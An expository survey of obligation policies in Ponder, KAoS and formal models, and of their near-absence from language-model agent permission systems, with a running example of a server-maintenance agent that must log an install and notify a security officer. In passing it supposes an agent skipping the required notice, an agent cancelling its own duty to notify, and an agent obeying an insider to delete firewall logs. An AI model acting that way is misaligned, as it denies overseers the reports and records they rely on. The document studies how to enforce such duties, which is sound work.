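# Obligation policies and their near-absence from language-model agent permission systems

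## What an obligation is and how it differs from a permission

An authorization policy determines whether an actor may perform an action in a shared computer system. For example, it might allow a ward nurse, but not a visiting contractor, to open a patient's record. An obligation requires some party to perform an action when a stated trigger occurs. For example, a nurse who opens the record of a patient on another ward must enter a reason. Around 2000, researchers and standards bodies wrote policy languages that could express both, including Ponder, KAoS and XACML. The permission systems that now govern AI agents built on language models mostly support only authorization policies. They can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person to decide.

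Permissions and obligations often come in pairs. *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2007) uses Minsky and Lockman's phrase "permissions with strings attached" for such pairs. In one of its examples, a developer may check out a critical file but must eventually check it back in. An obligation can also follow a refusal. In another example from the paper, after a user tries to open a document without the right credentials, the system must log every later attempt by that user to open documents.

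Some policy languages also count a duty to refrain as an obligation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes AOPL, a language for the policies of autonomous agents, in which permitted(e) means the agent may take action e, obl(e) means it must take e, and obl(¬e) means it must not. Duties to refrain are easier to handle than duties to act. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough set them aside in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (2006) because a centralized system can turn them into ordinary access rules and enforce them directly.

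Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers is about to install a software package on a production host, a machine that serves real customers. Company policy attaches three duties to the install: an operator must approve it first, the call must be logged, and the security officer must be notified within ten minutes.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of obligations. A system that installs software on a production host must then notify the chief information security officer, and compliance officers who open a regulated dataset have 60 seconds to record that they did so. The paper classes neither duty as an access-control rule, since each arises only because the system granted access. Such requirements are ordinary, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and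 cyber security agency, recommends human approval for high-impact agent actions and comprehensive logging.

### How software intercepts an agent's action

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it choose which to use, in what order and with what inputs. The model makes each choice through a tool call, a structured request to run a function, command or service, and the software around the model runs it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the agent's observable behaviour as a trace of messages, tool calls and results. Its monitors read that trace, not the model's internal reasoning.

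Two components control an action between its request and its execution. The policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts the action, and the policy decision point (PDP) evaluates policy and returns a decision, which the PEP carries out. Both terms are standard in access control. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the industry standards body OASIS, credits them to a joint effort of two internet and network-management groups.

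In AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, the agent framework first checks that a tool call is well formed. The interceptor then reduces the call to a triple of subject, action and resource (in the example, the agent, "install" and the host). A policy engine evaluates the triple and returns a verdict, together with any obligations attached to a permitted action. The framework then either runs the call or returns a message that it violates policy. The language model has no part in the verdict, so a clever prompt cannot change it.

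Permissions have to be checked at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in four other countries, warns that if a system evaluates entitlements only at start-up, attackers can exploit stale "allow" decisions. The same guidance describes an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, but no permission could have made the agent report that an insider had asked for it.

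### When a duty falls due, and on whom

A pre-obligation is a duty that someone must perform before the action attached to it may run. The operator's approval is an example. A post-obligation, such as the notice to the security officer, falls due after the action has run. An ongoing obligation holds for as long as the action or access lasts, such as a rule that a session recorder must keep running throughout the install. Dougherty and colleagues find this pattern in an earlier model by Park and Sandhu, where the only constraint on the future is a condition that must hold while the system retains access. Logging can be a pre-obligation or a post-obligation, depending on whether the policy requires a record of the attempt or of the result.

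Dougherty and colleagues would call the approval a "provision", their term for a condition on the past or present, because they reserve "obligation" for constraints on future behaviour. An example from Craven, Lobo and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, supports this distinction. Alice may delete classified files from her device if she notified their supplier ten minutes earlier and the supplier has not since asked her to keep them. Craven and colleagues write this as an authorization rule. It does not oblige Alice to notify anyone, because she can keep the files instead.

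An approval requirement can be just a condition on a permission. Under the rule "Permit the install if an operator has approved it", nobody fails in a duty if the approval never comes. The requirement becomes an obligation when the agent's request obliges the policy enforcement point (PEP) to ask an operator for approval, or obliges the operator to answer.

The duty bearer is the party that must carry out an obligation, and it need not be the party whose action triggered it. In an example from Irwin and colleagues, an employee submits a vacation request, and the human resources department must then review it and act on it within a week. In an agent system, the duty bearer could be the agent, the enforcement software or a person. The XACML standard assigns obligations to the enforcement software, which it calls the policy enforcement point (PEP). Craven and colleagues give an example with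 two duty bearers in sequence. A device that connects to a wireless server must provide a second identification within five minutes, and if it does not, the server must drop the connection within one second. The system can only monitor whether the device complies, because the device is outside its control, but the server is part of the system and can drop the connection itself.

In the install, a person is responsible for approval, and the PEP is well suited to logging. Either the agent or the PEP could be responsible for sending the notice, and that choice determines whether anyone can guarantee that it is sent.

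### A policy that returns duties as well as decisions

An ordinary PDP works as a function. A state of the system and a requested action go in, and permit or deny comes out. Dougherty and colleagues widen the output. They represent a run of a system as an infinite path of state and action pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on, and write Π for the set of all such paths. A policy then consists of a set of decisions Decs, a set of obligations Obls, and two functions:

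P : States × Actions → Decs × 2^Obls

γ : Obls → 2^Π

The expression 2^Obls is the set of all subsets of Obls, so P returns one decision and a set of obligations, which may be empty. The function γ maps each obligation to the set of paths that satisfy it. For the file check-out, P returns Permit and one obligation if the file is available and the developer has the right to edit it. Otherwise, P returns Deny and the empty set. The paths that satisfy the obligation are those with a later check-in.

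The install can be expressed in the same form. If the current state contains an operator's approval, P returns Permit with two obligations, one to log and one to notify. Otherwise, it returns Deny with no obligations. The paths that satisfy the obligation to notify are those on which a notice goes to the security officer within ten minutes. The approval is part of the condition under which P returns Permit, which matches the earlier "provision" reading.

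In the model, an obligation is discharged at a given stage if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, and violated if no continuation does. A notice at minute four discharges the duty, whatever the agent does next. If the ten minutes pass without a notice, the duty is violated, and nothing that happens later can change that. Without the deadline, a duty to notify "eventually" could remain neither discharged nor violated for as long as the system keeps running, because a notice might still come. But the model treats a halt as a state that repeats forever, so if only the agent can send the notice, the duty is violated as soon as the agent halts without having sent it. Irwin and colleagues conclude that every obligation should include a time window, since otherwise one can never say that someone has failed.

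Obligations can also have their own state. In a bug tracker, when one developer hands a bug to another, the duty to close it passes to the second developer. Dougherty and colleagues handle this by storing the current holder of the duty inside the obligation and updating it at each hand-off. Tracking who holds each duty is also a problem when agents delegate work to other agents.

### What blocking can and cannot enforce

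Firewalls, operating-system kernels and most agent permission systems watch each step and stop the ones that break a rule. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that mechanisms of this type can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. For a safety property, every forbidden run has a finite beginning from which no continuation is acceptable. Access control meets this test because the bad thing is the forbidden operation, and the monitor can halt the program just before it. A requirement that something good eventually happens does not meet the test, because any unfinished run might still satisfy the requirement.

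A duty with a deadline is a safety property, because a finite stretch of the run, such as ten minutes without a notice, is enough to break the rule. A monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider also pointed out that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) showed why deadlines are among them. The paper separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe, and it counts clock ticks among the latter. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure, by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. It has to accept a request followed by three ticks, because the delivery may still come, and if none does, it cannot prevent the fourth tick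 from breaking the rule.

The security officer's case is the same, with ten minutes in place of three units and notice in place of delivery. A PEP that kills the agent at minute nine stops it without notifying anybody.

Pre-obligations avoid this problem. A PEP can hold the install until the approval arrives and the log entry exists. If either never comes, the install never runs and the system has broken no rule. Approval is the one duty that a mechanism built for blocking can handle, which probably explains much of why it survives in systems that have dropped every other duty.

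Another solution is to give the enforcer the power to act. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) studies enforcers for the European Union's data protection law and classifies events by whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause them. Use of personal data is suppressable if the system always requests the enforcer's approval first. Erasure is causable if the system gives the enforcer an interface for deleting particular items. The paper's enforcer can also send commands without waiting for the system to do something. A PEP of this kind with access to a mail server could wait until minute nine and then send the notice itself if the agent had not.

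The duty is now enforceable, but it is no longer the user's. Irwin and colleagues had already observed that if a system can make an action happen, the action belongs to the system. Some acts still cannot be enforced. For example, a PEP can put a request in front of an operator but cannot make the operator read it, let alone read it carefully.

*The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring* (Xu and Fong, 2012) borrows from how human institutions handle duties that no one can force. A library may be unable to enforce "return the book eventually," but it can enforce "return it in three weeks or pay a dollar a day." One of the paper's software policies works the same way. An application needs the user's approval before each access to a critical document, and it may ask for approval only if it has logged its document accesses. If it misses a single log entry,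 it can no longer ask, so it loses access to all further critical documents. In the install example, an agent that had failed to notify the security officer could lose the right to install anything else. The monitor only ensures that the agent either notifies the officer or loses that right, and if the agent loses it, the officer may still not know what is running on the host.

### Accountability

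Irwin and colleagues accepted that violations will happen and asked what a system could still guarantee. They write an obligation as obl(s, a, O, [tₛ, tₑ]), which means that subject s must perform action a on the objects O between times tₛ and tₑ. A system is in an accountable state if every subject will have the privileges and resources to fulfill its obligations, as long as all the others fulfill theirs. The first subject to fail is then to blame, because only its own neglect could have caused the failure.

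Strong accountability requires that the subject be able to act at any moment in the time window, while weak accountability requires only that the subject be able to act at the end of it. Suppose Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20 but has no right to read it yet, and Bob must grant her that right between times 5 and 15. If Bob plans to act at time 14, Alice may try at time 12 and fail, even though Bob has not missed his deadline. The state is therefore not strongly accountable, but it is weakly accountable, because if Alice still cannot read the file at time 20, Bob is at fault.

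This adds a check to the formal model, made when permission is granted. A PDP that maintains accountability checks both whether the agent may install and whether it will be able to send the notice afterwards. If the agent's mail credential expires two minutes after the install, the state fails both definitions, and the PDP should refuse the install or change the duty. Irwin and colleagues mention a third, looser version, which requires only that the subject can act at some moment in the window, so the agent with the expiring credential would pass. They thought this version unsuitable for ordinary users, who would have to discover that moment, but possibly suitable for automated agents that can keep checking.

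In the fully general model, the check is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. It is quick when three conditions all hold: discharging one duty never creates another, a subject who can do something never loses the ability, and the order of actions makes no difference. If any one of these fails and nothing else is known about the system, the problem is intractable. The second condition is unrealistic for agents with temporary credentials, but the researchers also give a more concrete model in which administrators can revoke rights and the check remains tractable.

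Accountability guarantees that a diligent subject can do its duty, and that the subject at fault can be identified when a duty is not done. It does not guarantee that subjects are diligent, so a language model can have every privilege it needs and still end its session without sending the notice.

### Five questions

Xu and Fong went through the obligation policies in earlier research and found four recurring parts: a trigger, the obligation itself, a time constraint, and a penalty or reward. All but the obligation are optional. With agents it also matters who bears the duty and where the duty is written down, which gives five questions to put to any system that might govern the install:

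1. Who must act?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must that party do, and by when?
4. Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code?
5. What happens if nobody does it?

Policy documents often leave question 1 unanswered; for example, they require a log entry without specifying who must write it. The question is also useful for testing approval rules, often written "ask", which hold a tool call until a person or another reviewer accepts it. Such a rule clearly restrains the agent, but whether it also obliges the reviewer to do anything is a separate question.

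Question 4 arises because of hooks, pieces of code that an agent platform runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before or after a tool call. A hook can log every install even if no policy mentions logging. The log entries look the same as they would if a policy required them. But an auditor who reads the policy will not find the duty to log there, and a programmer can remove that duty by editing the hook, without changing the policy.

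The answer to question 5 depends on when the duty is due. A system fails closed if it blocks the action when a check or duty cannot be carried out, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. If the operator doesn't answer or the logging service is down, the PEP can still block the install or allow it. When the notice becomes overdue, the package has already been on the production host for ten minutes, so it is too late to block the install. The system can then alert someone else, remove the package or refuse the agent's next install, but only if someone has specified in advance which it should do.

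## Ponder: duties triggered by events

Ponder is a policy language for running large networks and distributed systems. Nicodemos Damianou, Naranker Dulay, Emil Lupu and Morris Sloman designed it at Imperial College London, drawing on ten years of work there on policy-based management. They wanted administrators to be able to change how a system behaves without reprogramming it (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000, *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*). Besides managing access rights, administrators had to disable accounts, look into firewall alerts and keep logs, so the language needed duties as well as permissions.

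A Ponder policy relates a subject (a person or an automated manager program) to a target, which is whatever the subject acts on. Policies usually name groups of subjects and targets, called domains, which work much like file directories. Moving a new employee into a domain gives them its permissions and duties without anyone editing a policy.

### Four kinds of policy

Authorization policies either permit an action (written auth+) or forbid it (auth–). One of the paper's examples forbids trainee test engineers to run performance tests on routers. An access controller on the target's host computer enforces the rule.

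Delegation policies let subjects pass on rights they already hold. For example, network administrators may lend domain administrators, for 24 hours, the right to enable and disable certain policies on network switches. When they do, trusted parts of the access control system create a new authorization policy for the recipient. Every delegation policy must name the authorization policy that grants the rights being delegated, so a subject cannot use a delegation policy to hand over a duty.

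Refrain policies state what a subject must not do even if it has permission. For instance, test engineers must not disclose results to analysts or developers while testing is in progress. An access controller on the receiving side would be poorly suited to enforcing this policy, since the analysts would probably be glad to have the results. Ponder therefore relies on the engineers to withhold them.

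Obligation policies state what a subject must do when an event occurs. The subject carries these out too.

### The parts of an obligation

Ponder's obligations are event-condition-action rules, which require an action when an event occurs and a condition holds. The form comes from active databases, which react automatically to events such as a change in the data. The Policy Description Language from Bell Labs also used it, and AgentSpec, a recent rule language for language-model agents, uses a similar form. Each Ponder rule also names its subject, the party that must perform the action.

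One of the published examples, loginFailure, deals with repeated failed logins. It has four of the six possible parts:

| Part | Keyword | In loginFailure |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `on` | `3*loginfail(userid)`: three consecutive failed logins with the same user ID |
| Subject | `subject` | `s = /NRegion/SecAdmin`: the region's security administrator |
| Target (optional) | `target` | `t = /NRegion/users ^ {userid}`: the user with that ID |
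| Action | `do` | `t.disable() -> s.log(userid)`: disable the user, then log the ID |
| Constraint (optional) | `when` | none |
| Exception (optional) | `catch` | none |

Suppose someone types the wrong password for the account "jsmith" three times. A monitoring service reports each failure as an event, and the third report completes the pattern after `on`. The rule now has a value for `userid`, which selects jsmith as the target. The security administrator, who may be a person or a program, calls `disable` on that user. The arrow puts the actions in sequence, so the administrator then logs the ID using its own operation. A separate authorization policy must give the administrator the right to disable users, because the designers deliberately kept permissions and obligations separate.

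Events other than access requests can also trigger duties. In another example, a timer triggers a secretary's duty to mail a report to the project manager every Monday. In the formal model, a policy decision point (PDP) returns duties along with its decision, but a Ponder permission returns no duties. The paper's login policies, for example, include an authorization that lets staff use the research computers and an obligation on a login agent to record who logged in where. Both are in the same group, but the permission would work the same way if an administrator deleted the obligation.

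### The software install in Ponder

The three duties in the install example could look like this:

```
inst oblig logInstall {
  on       installRequest(agentId, pkg, hostId) ;
  subject  s = /ops/auditLogger ;
  do       s.log(agentId, pkg, hostId) ;
}

inst oblig notifyOfficer {
  on       installDone(agentId, pkg, hostId) ;
  subject  /agents/maintenance ;
  target   t = /security/officer ;
  do       t.notify(pkg, hostId) ;
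  catch    pageDutyOfficer(hostId) ;
}

inst auth+ approvedInstall {
  subject  /agents/maintenance ;
  target   t = /hosts/production ;
  action   install(pkg) ;
  when     t.approvedPackage = pkg ;
}
```

Logging works well as an obligation if a record made alongside the install is good enough. The rule cannot make the install wait for the log entry, because an obligation responds to an event and cannot control the action that caused it.

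Ponder can express the notice but not its ten-minute limit. An obligation cannot include a deadline, and the `when` clause only restricts when the rule applies. An administrator could work around this by having the monitoring service raise an event if ten minutes pass without a notice, and writing another obligation to respond to that event.

Approval does not fit as an obligation at all. In the code above it is only a condition on a permission.

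Among the published examples, the "backing policies" in *Managing Security in Object-Based Distributed Systems Using Ponder*, by Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, come closest to an approval rule. They let a company chairman call an extraordinary meeting only with the backing of most of the board. The chairman's permission is initially disabled. A majority yes vote triggers a trusted agent's obligation to enable the permission and tell the chairman to call the meeting.

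For the install, the event would be an operator's approval, and the trusted agent would then enable the permission to install. This fails closed, since the permission stays disabled if no vote arrives. But no board member has a duty to vote. The example also has no rule that disables the permission again after the meeting, so copying it directly would let one approval cover every later install. The designers conceded that arbitrary backing conditions would probably need a separate scripting language.

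### Well-behaved subjects

Unlike access control, an obligation policy needs the subject's cooperation, because the subject interprets the policy and performs the actions. In *Policy Agents*, a talk on policy-based management, Sloman writes on the slide headed *Obligation Policy* that the approach "assumes well behaved subjects with no freedom of choice". Sloman adds in the notes that some other researchers did model the freedom to override an obligation.

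This assumption was reasonable for the manager programs of the time, because a program that runs a rule interpreter has no step at which it could decline. It was always less safe for people, whom Ponder also accepts as subjects. *Teleo-Reactive Policies for Managing Human-centric Pervasive Services*, by Marinovic, Twidle and colleagues including Dulay and Sloman, lists three conditions under which event-condition-action policies work well: the subject reliably executes an action on request, no available action has priority over another, and execution is instantaneous compared with how long the conditions stay valid. The paper finds that these three conditions do not generally hold once a service involves human agents.

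They do not generally hold for language-model agents either. Suppose the maintenance agent is a language model and `notifyOfficer` reaches it as a line in its instructions. When the install finishes, the model may skip the notice and go on to the next server, and nothing in Ponder would prevent or detect the omission. By contrast, an access controller blocks a trainee's router test even if the trainee tries to run it. So for an agent that may ignore an instruction, authorization and delegation policies can still be enforced, but obligation and refrain policies work only if the agent follows them.

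One solution is to make the software around the model the subject. That software can run the rule just as a manager program would have done in 2000, so the assumption holds again, but the duty then belongs to the software and no longer to the agent. Refrain policies benefit more from this change. Damianou and colleagues describe them as a kind of access control on the subject's side, and a policy enforcement point (PEP) on that side can intercept an agent's tool calls. The PEP can block a disclosure even if the recipient would have welcomed it.

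Another approach leaves the action to the agent but uses a separate rule engine to check for missed duties. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for in-car assistants. The agent drafts its actions, and the engine estimates the state of the car after them. For each window or seat that would then break a rule, the engine fills in the action that the rule requires. It then lists the required actions that the agent has neither taken nor included in its draft.

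### Failed and forgotten duties

Ponder's obligation syntax handles failure only through the `catch` clause, which runs an exception if the actions fail to execute. In `notifyOfficer`, if the mail server rejects the notice, the exception pages a duty officer. An obligation can also call a script. Damianou and colleagues suggest one that updates the software on every computer in a domain and restores the old version on all of them if any update fails.

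Both provisions deal with actions that somebody attempted. If the subject never tries, there is no failed action to catch, and the language has no way to say that a duty is outstanding or overdue. Ponder's answers to the five questions are therefore uneven:

1. **Who must act?** The subject, whom the policy names directly or through a role such as "service engineer".
2. **What triggers the duty?** An event, which can be a timer or a combination of other events. A `when` clause can narrow it further.
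3. **What must that party do, and by when?** The actions after `do`, with no deadline.
4. **Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code?** In the policy, although a script can hold the details. Anyone who edits the script changes the duty, so Ponder lets administrators write authorization policies that restrict access to scripts.
5. **What happens if nobody does it?** Nothing, unless an administrator has written another obligation for that case and the monitoring service can detect it.

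### What the event calculus added

In 2008 Craven and colleagues, including Lupu and Sloman, published a logical framework that includes both a deadline and a definition of failure for obligations. It can represent machine-translated policies from Ponder2, a later version of Ponder. The framework uses the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change over time, in which a fact made true by one event stays true until another event ends it.

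In this notation, the duty to notify the security officer is:

obl(agent, officer, notify, T + 0.1 s, T + 10 min, T + 0.1 s) ← do(agent, host, install, T)

Read from right to left, the rule means that if the agent performs the install at time T, it must notify the officer between a moment and ten minutes later. The last entry in the brackets is the time at which the agent incurs the duty. The agent violates the duty if the window closes before it sends the notice or the duty is revoked. A violation can trigger a further duty, perhaps for the PEP to remove the package. Because the framework covers violations, it doesn't depend on subjects always obeying.

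Revocation is an action like any other, and the authorization policies decide who may perform it. The framework allows the revoker to be an administrator or the subject that owes the duty, so an overly broad permission could let the maintenance agent cancel its own duty to notify.

The framework also lets administrators check a policy for problems before they deploy it. An administrator describes an unwanted situation, and a program works backwards to look for starting conditions, requests and outside events that would produce it, returning any it finds as a worked example. Administrators can use the same method to check whether a policy gives an answer to every request they care about, or whether two policies are equivalent.

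One such situation is a duty that the subject is never permitted to perform. KAoS's designers were also concerned about this kind of conflict. In the install example, one rule might require the agent to notify the officer, while another bars any agent that has just changed a production host from sending mail for an hour. Each rule seems sensible alone, but an agent subject to both is certain to violate one of them.

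The program needs a description of the system as well as the policies, because some apparent conflicts can never happen. Craven and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a patient's primary carer may read the patient's record but trainee nurses may not. These rules conflict only if a trainee nurse can become a primary carer, which the hospital's system may already prevent.

The test for an impossible duty reports a conflict only if the policy denies the action throughout the window, which makes it as lenient as the loosest version of accountability.

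## KAoS: duties for software agents

Ponder's obligations work only if the subject cooperates, but the designers of KAoS expected some agents to be buggy or malicious. KAoS is a set of policy services that Jeffrey Bradshaw, Andrzej Uszok and colleagues, mostly at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, developed from the mid-1990s with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. They wrote it first for software agents and later adapted it to robots and web services.

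In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues aim for policies that bind agents that have not consented to them and may not know about them, and for enforcement that, where possible, prevents harm instead of punishing it afterwards. Both aims are realistic for prohibitions, because a platform can block an action without the agent's help. Getting an agent to do something is harder, and the KAoS papers describe several attempts.

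### Four policy types

KAoS has two types of authorization and two types of obligation:

| Type | Effect | In the install example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | Maintenance agents may install approved packages on production hosts |
| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | Maintenance agents may not install anything on payment servers |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action when a trigger occurs | After an install on a production host, the agent must notify the security officer |
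| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | The agent need not notify the officer of routine virus-definition updates |

Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari, in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, define a negative obligation as an exception to a duty, or waiver. In Rei, a related language, the same thing is called a dispensation. The name "negative obligation" is misleading because an agent with a waiver may still do what the duty required. AOPL's obl(¬e) looks similar but means that the agent must not do e, which in KAoS would be a negative authorization.

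KAoS stores its policies in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for describing classes of things so that programs can reason about them. Each policy governs a class of actions, such as installs by a maintenance agent on a production host. Administrators write policies by picking terms from menus, without seeing the OWL.

Classes let one rule cover many cases. In *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues compare a rule that Robot X must beep before it moves with a rule that all robots must warn before they move. The second rule automatically covers robots that join later, and each robot can warn in its own way, perhaps by flashing its lights. A duty to "notify the security officer" could cover email, chat and pager messages if somebody has classified all three as notifications.

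### One decision, step by step

KAoS calls its policy enforcement point (PEP) an enforcer and its policy decision point (PDP) a guard. The guard keeps a local copy of the relevant policies. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services*, set out how the system reaches a decision. For the install, it would go like this:

1. The enforcer intercepts the install, and the guard describes the intended action: which agent wants to install which package on which host.
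2. KAoS finds every policy whose class of actions includes this one. Suppose it finds a general ban on changing production hosts, a permission for maintenance agents to install approved packages, and the duties to log and notify.
3. It sorts these policies by precedence and looks for the dominating authorization, meaning the highest-ranking policy that permits or forbids the action. Here the permission outranks the ban.
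4. Because the dominating authorization is positive, KAoS collects the obligations that the install triggers, again in order of precedence.
5. It returns the decision and the obligations to the enforcement mechanisms, which must block forbidden actions and see that the duties are done.

Unlike Ponder's permissions, this decision comes with duties attached, as in Dougherty and colleagues' model.

If the ban had ranked higher, step 4 would have produced nothing, so a refusal does not create any duties by itself. An administrator who wants the officer to be told about refused installs has to write an obligation that the failure triggers. The designers did this in a robot demonstration for NASA.

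Each domain, or group of agents, has a default for actions that no policy covers. A "tyrannical" domain forbids them, and a "laissez-faire" domain permits them. The guard may also receive an incomplete description, such as an install request that does not name the host. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* reports that the guard then assumes the missing value falls under any relevant prohibition and outside any relevant permission. The guard therefore fails closed on missing information, at least when the domain's default is to forbid.

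### Who performs the duty

In 2003 KAoS could represent obligations and check them for conflicts, but it could enforce only authorizations. Uszok and colleagues explained that no preventive mechanism can enforce an obligation. They planned to add monitors and enablers.

A monitor checks whether the agent does its duty. In Bradshaw and colleagues' example, an agent must report its status to its supervisor every five minutes. If a report doesn't arrive, the monitor can try to diagnose and fix the problem. It can also impose a sanction, such as reducing the agent's permissions or publishing the lapse to a reputation service. An enabler helps the agent do its duty or does it for the agent. In the same example, the enabler queries the agent's status every five minutes and sends the report itself.

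By 2004 the group had built an enforcer for web services that could perform obligations by calling other services. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) described a guard that returns a ranked list of duties to the agent that asked about an action. If the same event creates duties for others, KAoS tries to locate them and forward the duties to them. Administrators can also plug in an "Obligation Monitor", which reports apparent violations to the people responsible, and an "Obligation Redirector", which passes a duty to another party.

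Of these methods, only performing the duty on the agent's behalf meets the original aim of working without the agent's cooperation. An agent can ignore a list of duties, and a monitor acts after the agent has failed to perform a duty.

An enabler could reliably notify the security officer, because the description of the install includes the agent, package and host, but it could not supply anything only the agent knows, such as why it chose that package.

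### When a duty meets a prohibition

KAoS checks for contradictions before a new policy takes effect. It looks for three kinds of conflict:

- One policy permits an action and another forbids it.
- One policy requires an action and another waives the requirement.
- One policy requires an action and another forbids it.

The last of these is the most serious, since the agent has to break one of the two policies.

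KAoS reports a conflict if two policies are of opposing types and their classes of action overlap. A theorem prover computes the overlap, so KAoS can find a conflict even if one policy mentions "communication" and the other "email to the security officer". This test is stricter than the one in Craven and colleagues' framework.

In 2003, KAoS ranked conflicting policies by priority number and time of last update, favouring higher numbers and more recent updates. It then applied *harmonization* to the lower-ranking policy, removing only as much of it as necessary to resolve the conflict.

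Take the conflict between the duty to notify the security officer and the one-hour ban on messages from agents that have just changed a production host. Each policy can be treated as a set of sender and recipient pairs. Let A be all the agents that have just changed a production host, M the maintenance agents among them, R all possible recipients, and o the officer. During that hour the ban covers A × R, which means every pairing of a sender in A with a recipient in R, and the duty covers M × {o}. If the duty has the higher priority, KAoS subtracts it from the ban:

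(A × R) \ (M × {o}) = ((A \ M) × R) ∪ (M × (R \ {o}))

The backslash means "except", and ∪ joins the two parts. Each part becomes a new ban. The first stops agents other than maintenance agents from messaging anyone, and the second stops maintenance agents from messaging anyone except the officer. Both have the same priority as the old ban, and KAoS keeps a pointer to the original so that an administrator can restore it.

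The same method works with more than two properties. In a military scenario from Bradshaw and colleagues, the fictional country of Arabello forbids agents in its headquarters domain to communicate with outsiders. A higher-ranking policy allows the headquarters intelligence agent to send reports about enemy submarines to coalition partners. KAoS replaces the original ban with three narrower ones. The first covers every headquarters agent except the intelligence agent. The second forbids the intelligence agent to contact anyone outside the coalition, and the third forbids it to send coalition partners any message that fails a content filter.

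In the install example, harmonization removes the ban on the notice but does not grant permission to send it, so in a tyrannical domain the agent would also need a positive authorization to message the officer. None of the three conflict types covers a duty that lacks a permission.

The result is worse if the ban has the higher priority. KAoS then subtracts the ban from the duty. The ban covers every maintenance agent that has just installed something, so the duty applies to none of them during that hour. The policies are consistent, but the officer isn't told about the installs within the ten minutes. KAoS shows administrators the outcome for approval, so an attentive one could catch the problem.

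If the ranking does not settle a conflict, the administrator has to resolve it. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists the options: remove one of the policies, change a priority, harmonize the policies, or split a policy into an overlapping part and a remainder with separate priorities. Splitting was still in development.

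By 2008 KAoS instead rejected a new policy that conflicted with an existing one of equal rank. It left policies of unequal rank unchanged and relied on their ranking at run time. If the ban outranked the duty, the guard would presumably permit the install, require the agent to notify the officer, and then block the message when the agent tried to send it.

A duty can be impossible to fulfil even when no policies conflict. Jung and colleagues mention agents with too many earlier obligations and systems with too few resources, and they hoped KAoS would later suggest ways to relax such demands. Irwin and colleagues' accountability check would also catch a mail credential that expires too soon, which a search for conflicting policies would miss.

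### Duties toward people in KAoS applications

Johnson and colleagues describe the clearest examples, two demonstrations with physical robots. In the first, for NASA, an astronaut on a simulated Mars mission asked one of two nearby robots to take a picture. The robot had to move closer first, but a policy prohibited it from moving because of an earlier task, so the request failed.

The failure triggered two duties. The robot had to notify the astronaut and, after checking that the astronaut agreed, try to delegate the picture to another robot that could take it. Another policy obliged the second robot to beep before moving. The operator had written policies to handle the notification, delegation and warning, so the robots' own software only had to make them move, beep and take pictures.

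The check with the astronaut is close to an approval rule written as an obligation, because the robot had to seek agreement and could not simply give up. The obligation was the robot's, though, and the astronaut had no stated duty to answer.

In the second demonstration, for the US Office of Naval Research, one person supervised four robots searching for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. A robot that found an object it could not classify well enough had to get help. The network software could move robots to restore lost communications, but a policy required the supervisor's approval first, because an unexplained change of behaviour might alarm the supervisor or harm the mission. Johnson and colleagues describe this policy as a constraint on the software, and it reads more like a condition on a permission than a duty to ask.

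In these demonstrations, policies outside a robot's own code triggered duties toward people, and the robots carried out those duties. Johnson and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably this worked. They name quantitative metrics as their next step. The robots also did not use a language model to decide whether to follow an instruction.

A third project, KAoS, added a duty to a plan before anything ran. Uszok and colleagues were testing this capability with a fictional scenario in which a coalition rescues an airman from the Red Sea. A planning program drafts the rescue plan and submits it to KAoS, which finds a policy that the coalition commander must be notified once the airman is safe. KAoS inserts a call to a notification service and returns the plan. For the install, KAoS would add "notify the security officer" to the agent's plan, but some program would still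 have to run that step.

Other duties appear only as suggestions or examples. The same article describes a hypothetical policy that requires an audit service to register transactions, and suggests that KAoS might generate steps to preserve a record of how a calculation was made. Uszok and colleagues use the logging of secret messages to illustrate how an obligation can refer to its trigger. They also describe a working system for sharing sensitive documents with soldiers, which uses policies to identify when human approval could allow a release, but they do not say that anyone has a duty to request or give it.

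### The five questions

1. Who must act? The actor that the policy names, which can be a person, a program or a whole class, such as every robot except one. The Obligation Redirector can pass the duty to somebody else.
2. What triggers the duty? An action or event, including a failure or the passing of a set time. A policy can also depend on history or current conditions, for example applying only if an agent has done something at least twice in the last five days.
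3. What must that party do, and by when? An action that the policy describes as precisely as the administrator likes. The standard sentence form has no separate place for a deadline, though time can be one of an action's properties. Uszok and colleagues still listed the handling of time as future research in 2008.
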